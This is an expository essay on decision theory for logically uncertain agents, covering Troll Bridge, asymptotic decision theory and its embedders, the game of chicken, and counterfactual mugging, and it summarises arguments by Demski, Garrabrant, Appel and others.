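An agent can make its exploration visible to a weaker predictor by deciding early whether to explore. It bases this decision on the inductor's prices at a much earlier stage than the one it uses to choose its action. Any predictor that has run past that stage can then work out whether the agent will explore. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the box would then be full when the agent explored by one-boxing, and the agent would learn that one-boxing pays.

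Nisan Stiennon explained in 2018 why this only postpones the problem. If the predictor can work out that the agent is not exploring, so can the agent, because its inductor has run for even longer. In a round without exploration, the agent therefore assigns negligible probability to the actions it will not take, and it is again dividing by a probability close to zero.

Stiennon turned this into a test for proposed accounts of counterfactuals. An agent receives an accurate prior about its own behaviour and an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. It must state what each action would yield, and it is judged on its utility and the accuracy of its forecast for the action it takes. If it ignores the observation, it can condition on every action, because exploration gives them all positive probability, but it loses any other information the observation contains. If it updates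 on the observation, some actions drop to probability zero, and it can't condition on those. Stiennon left open what a good agent would do.

A reader of this proposal called exploration a hack. Trying an inferior action makes sense in a repeated problem, where the information will be useful later. That reason doesn't apply when an agent explores to give meaning to the alternatives in a single decision. The reader thought the agent should instead rely on its natural uncertainty about what it will do, which lasts as long as it might still find a good argument for another option.

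### Troll Bridge

The failures so far depend on how well someone else can predict the agent. In Troll Bridge, the agent instead rejects a safe action because of its own logical reasoning. Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing safely is worth +10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. An exploring agent crosses for a dumb reason if it crosses as an exploration step or if Peano arithmetic, the theory in which it reasons, is inconsistent.

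The agent faces the bridge repeatedly. With a small probability it explores, and flips a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it first applies the chicken rule, taking any action to which it assigns probability zero. If there is no such action, it takes the one with the higher expected utility. Assume that its probabilities respect logic, so that it is certain of whatever it has proved and gives probability zero only to what it has refuted. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The agent can reason as follows:

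1. Suppose that C has a proof and the agent has found it.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses in this round.
3. By step 1, the agent expected −10 from crossing. It can also prove that staying put yields 0. So, if arithmetic is consistent, it did not cross because crossing had the higher expected utility.
4. That leaves exploration or the chicken rule. The chicken rule applies only if arithmetic has refuted the crossing that actually takes place, in which case arithmetic is inconsistent.
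5. In either case, the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10.
6. Dropping the supposition in step 2, we have shown that if C has a proof, then C is true.
7. The agent's theory can carry out all of this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

Once the agent finds this proof, it expects −10 from crossing and stops crossing. From then on it crosses only when it explores, and each of those crossings ends in an explosion.

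Demski reports that the argument also applies to LIEDT, though he omits the derivation, which is more complicated. LIEDT may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 on each deliberate crossing and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. The earlier safe crossings don't prevent this, because a logical inductor must eventually give full weight to anything its theory proves.

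The agent also does not weigh risks in any ordinary sense. Demski notes that in a simpler version with the chicken rule but no random exploration, the agent would give up the +10 even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001. It would do so no matter how confident it initially was that arithmetic is consistent.

One reader found the reasoning sane, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove its own consistency, so if it crosses this particular bridge, something must have gone wrong with its logic. Demski largely accepts this as a defence of the purely proof-based agent's refusal to cross. But an agent that uses probabilities should be able to cross as a calculated risk.

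He compares its reasoning to that of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player thinks that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. The move looks bad only because the player assumes that making it would show incompetence.

Another reader suggested that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the proof. But the proof is short and an inductor's early beliefs are unreliable, so an agent that stops early enough to miss the proof may not have thought enough to make good decisions. Finding a rule for which thoughts to avoid would also be hard.

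The chicken rule was meant to block spurious proofs, but in Troll Bridge it leads to another misleading proof. Dropping the rule would bring back the original spurious proofs, which are much more common.

### Whether the troll is unfair

Appel argues in *Musings on Exploration* that Troll Bridge is a poor objection to exploration because the troll punishes exploration itself. We learn what causes what largely by trying things at random, and no method should be expected to do well where that is impossible. Appel finds versions of the problem for most standard algorithms that balance trying new options against using familiar ones. For instance, if an algorithm adds a bonus for the information an action may provide, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is large. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they felt like doing something unusual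 to see what would happen.

Demski answers by considering an ordinary reinforcement learner, which explores but does not reason about proofs. A troll that punishes exploration may keep it from ever learning to cross. But if the learner starts out optimistic enough about the bridge, it crosses by choice, receives +10 and keeps crossing. Its success depends on its initial beliefs, whereas the agent in Troll Bridge refuses to cross regardless of what it believed at first.

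The learner's problem would be just as hopeless if the troll also punished any crossing that lacks a record of earlier successes, because no agent could then build up such a record. But refusing to cross would then be sensible, so it wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the agent.

Appel's objection is sound for an agent that knows the bridge only through exploration, since every crossing it sees ends badly. The objection does not apply to LIEDT after a long run of safe, deliberate crossings. By then LIEDT has the evidence that Appel says the troll withholds, but a proof about its own reasoning overrides that evidence.

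### Agreement without derivation

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski proposed a solution. It starts from the claim, which seems to make the problem worse, that rational counterfactual expectations must equal conditional ones, as evidential decision theory holds. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its expectation conditional on that action, a bookmaker can offer it a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

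Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) also describes scenarios in which an agent following causal decision theory voluntarily loses money, including one with a series of bets over time. In a simplified version of the problem given by Oesterheld and colleagues, one option pays 1/2, and a second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. The second option therefore pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, but an agent that is sure it will take the first may reason that the second would have paid 1. The second option then has a counterfactual value of 1 and a conditional value of 0, and an agent that acts on the counterfactual value gets nothing.

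But an agent that computes its expectations by conditioning gets Troll Bridge wrong. Eisenstat had favoured treating counterfactuals as subjective beliefs that need only satisfy a few constraints, much as probability theory does not dictate a person's initial beliefs. The main constraint is that if the agent takes an action, the action's counterfactual consequences must match what really happens. An agent with such beliefs can prove that crossing leads to −10 and still expect +10 from it, which blocks step 3 of the argument. Demski thought this too permissive, because it lets the two kinds of expectation differ and an agent keep two-boxing. Eisenstat came to accept the betting argument.

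Demski proposes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in every real situation, without the agent computing one from the other. Suppose both expectations are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If the agent had proved C, as step 1 supposes, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at +10. The agent would then cross because it expected to gain, and the bridge would hold. Step 6 therefore no longer follows, so this argument doesn't prove C, and the conditional expectation also stays at +10. The two expectations would differ only in the hypothetical case where the agent has proved C, which never arises.

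It is difficult to explain why they would agree everywhere else. Demski considers a repeated Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, where the small box contains $1 and the large one may contain $10. Under one hypothesis, the prediction is fixed, so two-boxing always adds $1. Under another, one-boxing yields $10 and two-boxing yields $1. Suppose the agent one-boxes and receives $10. Under the first hypothesis, two-boxing would have paid $11. Nothing ever refutes this, because the agent did not two-box, and traders who bet that two-boxing would have paid $1 probably lose their money.

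Conditional contracts avoid that loss because they refund the stake when the condition is false. But when a trader builds them from ordinary shares, their prices respond to proofs, and the Troll Bridge argument applies again. Demski therefore wanted a new kind of conditional contract as a basic item in the market. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would not by itself change its price, and traders could profit from betting on an explosion only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. He conceded in the discussion that this sounded like "a huge hack". A commenter objected that an agent should not simply keep believing that crossing is worth +10, and needs a way to correct counterfactuals that turn out wrong.

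Demski thought these directions had a high chance of basically solving the problem, but he had not built a theory that did what he described. Nobody appears to have built one since. Oesterheld and colleagues built a working theory two years later, but it assigns no values to options the agent does not take, so it does not explain how two kinds of expectation could agree. Meulemans and colleagues' agents still compute an action's value by conditioning on it.

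Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach judges a policy by its worst case over a set of probability distributions. A 2025 version reaches the favoured answers in two predictor problems, Newcomb's problem and XOR Blackmail, if the agent faces them often enough. But it does not require the agent to reason logically, and Demski observed in 2021 that it is unclear how to pose an interesting Troll Bridge for such a learner.

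Demski's later essay, *FixDT*, concerns agents whose probabilities influence the world. Such an agent considers which probabilities would be accurate if it adopted them, and picks the ones with the best results. Demski doubts that it could learn which probabilities these are. Like Garrabrant's wealthy trader, a hypothesis that wrongly rules out a good option is never penalized for the mistake. He thinks the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues may be the best remedy, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

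## Asymptotic decision theory: testing models of the problem instead of conditioning

In late 2016, some months before he published the wealthy-trader counterexample, Garrabrant worked with others on an agent that does not condition on its own actions. Their asymptotic decision theory (ADT) treats a decision problem as a function that takes an agent as input and returns the utility that agent gets. To work out what would happen if it acted differently, the agent considers what the function returns for a different agent. This is always well defined, because evaluating the function on an agent that always takes the 10 does not contradict any fact about what the real agent does. However, the agent must find out which function describes its situation.

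Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposed another way to avoid conditioning. In this approach, traders receive a possible action as input and earn money only for predictions about the action the agent takes. Benson-Tilsen expected the approach to suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

### Embedders and the reality filter

Garrabrant calls the function an embedder. In the version of ADT that Appel wrote up in September 2018, an embedder may use random numbers and returns a utility between 0 and 1. The agent also has a finite strategy set, which contains simple agents it can copy, such as "always take the 5". Each embedder F has an argmax agent, which in every round copies the strategy with the highest expected utility in F according to the logical inductor.

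Appel measures success by dominance. An agent a dominates an agent b on F if

lim sup (1/n) · [(F₁(b) − F₁(a)) + … + (Fₙ(b) − Fₙ(a))] ≤ 0

So a's total shortfall against b may keep growing, but it must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, a condition also called sublinear regret.

ADT starts with a finite list of embedders, a strategy set and a series of tolerances δₙ that shrink to zero. After each round, the inductor learns the utility the agent received. In round n, ADT does the following:

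1. It keeps each embedder F for which |Eₙ(Fₙ(ADT)) − Eₙ(Uₙ)| < δₙ. In other words, the utility that F returns for ADT itself must match the utility ADT expects in reality. This is the reality filter.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates the score of that embedder's argmax agent.
3. It chooses the embedder with the highest estimate.
4. It does what the argmax agent for that embedder does.

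In the five-and-ten problem, a correct embedder returns 1 for "always take the 10". The inductor can learn this by running the function, even if the real agent never takes the 10. A wealthy trader who bets that the answer is 0 therefore loses money without the agent having to explore. If another embedder wrongly returns 1 for taking the 5, ADT may act on it for a while, but it then receives only 0.5 and the embedder fails the reality filter.

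### One-boxing without experiments

ADT's main success is on the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, where exploring agents learn to two-box. In Appel's version, two-boxing pays $1,000, and the agent also receives $1,000,000 times the weaker predictor's probability that the agent will one-box.

One embedder uses its input agent both as the one who chooses and as the one whose choice the predictor tries to foresee. Even a weak predictor can tell what a very simple agent will do, so "always one-box" scores about $1,000,000 in this embedder and "always two-box" scores about $1,000. The argmax agent therefore copies "always one-box". If ADT acts on this embedder, it one-boxes in every round, the predictor comes to expect that, and ADT actually receives about $1,000,000. Appel was about 90 percent sure that ADT also gets XOR Blackmail right.

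ADT's choice also depends on the other embedders on the list. Suppose one of them changes only the choice and leaves the prediction at q, the probability the predictor assigns to the real agent one-boxing. Both embedders return the same utility for ADT itself, so both pass the reality filter. Two-boxing is the best choice under the embedder with the fixed prediction, and its score of 1,000,000q + 1,000 exceeds $1,000,000 when q is above 0.999. ADT therefore two-boxes in about one round in a thousand, which keeps q near 0.999, and earns about $999,000 per round. The loss is small here, but ADT loses more from a similar conflict between embedders in the game of chicken.

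### Chicken

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. In 2017 Demski argued in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* that two ADT agents would crash. He considered three embedders, all of which make the input agent player 1:

- The copy embedder makes the input agent player 2 as well.
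- The spoofer embedder makes player 2 an ADT agent that believes it is playing against the input agent.
- The delusion embedder makes player 2 an ADT agent that believes it is playing against an ADT agent, whatever the input agent is.

Demski argued that when the input agent is ADT, all three describe the real game and pass the reality filter. The spoofer gives the highest score, because an opponent that knows it faces an agent that always goes straight will learn to swerve. Each ADT agent therefore goes straight, as if it moved first and the other had to adapt.

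Demski thought the fault lay in the choice of embedder, not in ADT's expectation that it will get another agent's results by copying its strategy. That expectation also makes ADT one-box in Agent Simulates Predictor, so removing it would probably have undone that success. He blamed the reality filter, which tests embedders on the ADT agent when it should test them on the policy that ADT finally selects. "Always go straight" earns more in the spoofer than in reality, so the revised test would reject the spoofer. He suspected that it might also turn ADT into something like LIEDT.

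Appel replied in 2018 that Demski had used the name ADT for two different agents. The spoofer's player 2 considers only one embedder, in which it faces the input agent, but the real player 2 considers all three. If the real agents settled on going straight, they would keep crashing, while the spoofer's player 2 would learn to swerve and the spoofer would keep returning a high utility. The spoofer would then fail the reality filter. Swerving is the better choice under the other two embedders, so the agents cannot settle on going straight.

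A commenter who had helped invent ADT tried to restore the objection with a new embedder, in which the opponent recognises which program it is facing. Against ADT, this opponent does what the real one does, so the embedder provably matches reality and always passes the test. Against a program that never swerves, the opponent swerves. ADT therefore calculates a high score for never swerving, and crashes. Appel pointed out that the original paper required embedders to be continuous: if two agents' actions converge, their utilities must converge too. The commenter agreed that this rules out the new embedder. Whether ADT crashes thus depends on whether its list may contain embedders that distinguish agents that act alike.

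### A box problem and a faulty proof

The original paper also had a theorem that the argmax agent dominates every strategy in its set. The theorem covered few problems, since it required strategies and payoffs to converge, and it didn't even cover predicting a sequence of bits. Appel argued that the theorem was also false.

In Appel's first example, the agent must take either a plain box or a shiny box that is itself worth $10. A predictor works out which one the argmax agent would take and puts $1,000 in the other. Let p be the probability that the argmax agent takes the shiny box. "Always take the plain box" earns 1,000p on average, and "always take the shiny box" earns 1,000(1 − p) + 10. The more likely the argmax agent is to take one box, the better the other looks, because the money is more likely to be there. The two strategies balance at p = 0.505, where each earns $505. The argmax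 agent never gets the $1,000. It gets only the shiny box's $10, in 50.5 percent of rounds, so it earns $5.05 on average.

Experience does not correct this, because the agent is right that it would have earned more from the other box. The problem is also fair in the paper's sense, since anyone who takes the same box gets the same payoff. Appel concluded that any decision theory that evaluates actions by plugging them into a function is vulnerable to such problems.

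In Appel's other, more ordinary example, two players win 1 if they make the same move, and both choose with the same probabilities. Either move scores 1 if both players always make it. The original paper's agent used a continuous approximation of "pick the best", which splits evenly between equally good strategies, so both players choose at random and match only half the time. This contradicts the proof's assumption that a mixture of two equally good strategies is as good as either.

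The commenter who had helped invent ADT replied that nobody can pose the box problem for the original theory. Its theorem is about the agent's behaviour in the limit as a parameter goes to zero. This limit may not be computable, and if it isn't, no embedder can contain a predictor that computes it. Appel agreed. The commenter accepted that the coordination example exposed an error in the proof, but thought that something like the theorem might still be true.

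Appel also tried to define fairness more strictly. An embedder is regret-free if, in the long run, its own argmax agent expects to do at least as well in it as any other embedder's argmax agent would. The box problem fails this test because an agent that optimised for a world where only the plain box pays would always take that box and earn $505. If the predictor instead targets whoever is choosing, the problem is regret-free, and no agent can earn more than $10. Appel conjectured that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT dominates the argmax agent of each embedder that keeps passing the reality filter.

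### The October 2018 repair

Chicken turned out to be a counterexample to this conjecture. Suppose an ADT agent plays against an identical ADT agent. Swerving is worth 0.8, and going straight is worth 1 if the other player swerves and 0 otherwise. Besides the two pure strategies, the agent can use a random number generator to swerve 90 percent of the time. Its list contains the copy and delusion embedders.

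In the copy embedder, the random strategy is best, with a score of 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.81. But if ADT always used it, the opponent would swerve 90 percent of the time, and going straight would score 0.9 in the delusion embedder. ADT would then switch to the delusion embedder. If ADT always acted on the delusion embedder, the opponent's chance of swerving would settle at 0.8, where both moves are worth 0.8, and the copy embedder would look better again.

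Appel found a stable mixture in which ADT acts on the copy embedder in 90 percent of rounds and on the delusion embedder in the rest. The opponent then swerves in 0.9 · 0.9 = 81 percent of rounds, so going straight also scores 0.81 under the delusion embedder. But the opponent switches to the delusion embedder in the same rounds as ADT, so they crash every time ADT acts on it. ADT therefore averages 0.9 · 0.81 = 0.729, which falls short of the 0.81 score by 0.081 per round forever.

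In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), Appel traces this to a gap between two estimates. The first, from putting "go straight" into the delusion embedder, is 0.81. The second, from putting in ADT itself and counting only the rounds in which ADT acts on the delusion embedder, is 0. The title refers to the case where such causal and evidential estimates agree.

The conditional estimate is more accurate, but ADT can't simply use it everywhere, because a wealthy trader could distort it for any embedder that ADT never acts on. Appel therefore multiplies the gap by the probability that ADT acts on the embedder:

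Pₙ(ADT acts on F) · |Eₙ(Fₙ(argmax agent for F)) − Eₙ(Fₙ(ADT) | ADT acts on F)| < δₙ

An embedder must meet this condition as well as the reality filter. In the chicken example, the left-hand side is 0.1 · 0.81 = 0.081 for the delusion embedder, which fails once the tolerance is below 0.081, and zero for the copy embedder. If ADT almost never acts on an embedder, the left-hand side is small even when the conditional estimate is wrong. Appel tightened the reality filter in the same way, so an embedder must now match real utility both on average and, for each embedder, in the rounds in which ADT acts on it.

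With these filters, Appel proved that ADT has sublinear regret relative to the argmax agent for an embedder T on its finite list, if four conditions hold:

- The average gap between expected and real utility goes to zero.
- The average gap between the expected and real scores of T's argmax agent goes to zero.
- T passes the tightened reality filter in the long run.
- T passes the new filter in the long run.

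The embedder that ADT chooses always scores at least as high as T. If ADT chooses an embedder with more than negligible probability, the new filter makes the embedder's score match the utility ADT gets in it, and the reality filter makes that utility match what ADT gets in reality. On average, ADT's real utility is therefore at least about as high as T's score.

Appel considers the condition on real utility plausible, because the inductor sees that utility soon after each round. The inductor may get little feedback on what T's argmax agent would have earned, so the problem must be "nice" enough for it to learn this. The new filter may also reject a correct description of the problem. Appel observes that in the known examples of this, another equally accurate embedder seems to pass.

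The filter appears to undo ADT's success in Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose the list again contains an embedder that recommends one-boxing and another, with a fixed prediction, that recommends two-boxing. The one-boxing embedder gives a score of $1,000,000, but ADT gets only $1,000,000q when it acts on that embedder. This gap closes only as q approaches 1, and then the two-boxing embedder offers more. ADT can therefore act on the one-boxing embedder only in a vanishing share of rounds, and it learns to two-box. The two-boxing embedder has no such gap, because the predictor can't tell in which rounds ADT will use it. Demski had suspected that a better filter would make ADT resemble LIEDT in this way.

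A finite list is also a serious limitation, because an agent in an unfamiliar world would need to keep adding hypotheses. But choosing optimistically from an infinite list can fail badly. Suppose pressing a button always gives an electric shock, and for every n there is an embedder in which the shocks stop after n presses and each later press gives a reward of 1. ADT keeps pressing, because some embedder always fits the shocks so far and predicts a reward for the next press. A commenter suggested penalising complex embedders.

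Appel tried to extend the theorem to a slowly growing list and ran into several obstacles. A trader can profit when a price gives a failing embedder too high a probability, but this profit shrinks as the probability is spread over more embedders. The tolerances must also shrink faster than the list grows, but if they shrink too fast, even the true embedder fails. Appel thought the largest obstacle was guaranteeing that the true embedder passes at any given level of strictness, since its error may go to zero too slowly for any computable schedule.

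### Counterfactual mugging

Both ADT and the exploring agents also fail on the second obstacle in Garrabrant's April 2017 post, which concerns facts the agent has already learned. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version in which a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once the agent has seen heads, paying just loses it $10.

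In Garrabrant's version, the agent knows a random bit bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a much more powerful predictor does not. The agent outputs 5 or 10, and its utility is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ · 100 · Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000

where Qₙ is the predictor's probability. When the bit is 1, the agent gains from being expected to take the 5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1, which earns 0.005 and 0.11, or 0.0575 on average. But an agent that sees the bit first has no reason to do this. If the bit is 0, the prediction is worth nothing to it. If the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise. It therefore learns to take the 10 in both cases and earns about 0.01.

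Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. People who sometimes have secrets may do better if they always act as if they have one. This has some social downsides, but it keeps their behaviour from revealing when they do. Similarly, an agent that doesn't yet know the bit would want to commit to taking the 5 when the bit is 0, so it would prefer to replace its own decision theory.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, solves such problems for an ordinary Bayesian agent. The agent follows the policy that looks best according to its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. A logical inductor has no suitable prior, because its first prices can be almost anything and its later prices do not come from conditioning the first ones on theorems. If Omega's coin is a digit of π, an agent that has calculated the digit has no earlier set of sensible beliefs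 in which both outcomes were possible.

The post *universal inductors* suggested a variant that might help. A universal inductor is a proper probability distribution at every stage and learns about a theory such as Peano arithmetic only by conditioning on its theorems. But Garrabrant explains in *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* that it is uncertain about which theory it is in, while counterfactual mugging requires uncertainty about the result of a calculation. The digits of π follow a simple rule, and a sequence that matches them for a long time and then departs from them is much more complex. Given the early digits, a powerful universal inductor therefore assigns higher probability to the true later ones, even if it is still uncertain whether it is in Peano arithmetic.

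ADT refuses to pay when the coin is a digit of π, because it uses the inductor's best current estimate of utility in the present round. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski proposed averaging over rounds instead. He assumes that a sound notion of logical counterfactual is already available. In his example, Omega asks for $100 or pays $10,000 depending on successive digits of π. A policy of paying earns an average of about $4,950 per round, so the agent adopts it and pays even when it knows the digit. But the result depends on how the problems are grouped. If the sequence contains only the rounds in which Omega asks for money, paying always loses.

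Another suggestion was to use little computation to choose a strategy and much more to carry it out. The agent then chooses before it knows the digit, but there is no principled way to decide how much less computation to use for the choice.

Demski and colleagues think that an updateless agent should still use later information when doing so has no downside. They consider a coin of unknown bias and let the agent watch some practice flips before the mugging. If Omega asks only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. They want an agent to treat its calculations the same way, so that poor early beliefs do little damage.

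It is unclear, though, what counts as an observation when an agent only thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's entire set of beliefs, but a sentence that lists every price the inductor has assigned is longer than any sentence it has priced. In unpublished work, Eisenstat modified logical induction by adding constraints on beliefs about such long sentences, so that changes in the inductor's prices can again be read as Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further constraints would allow a version of updateless decision theory to work with these beliefs, but they have not proved it.
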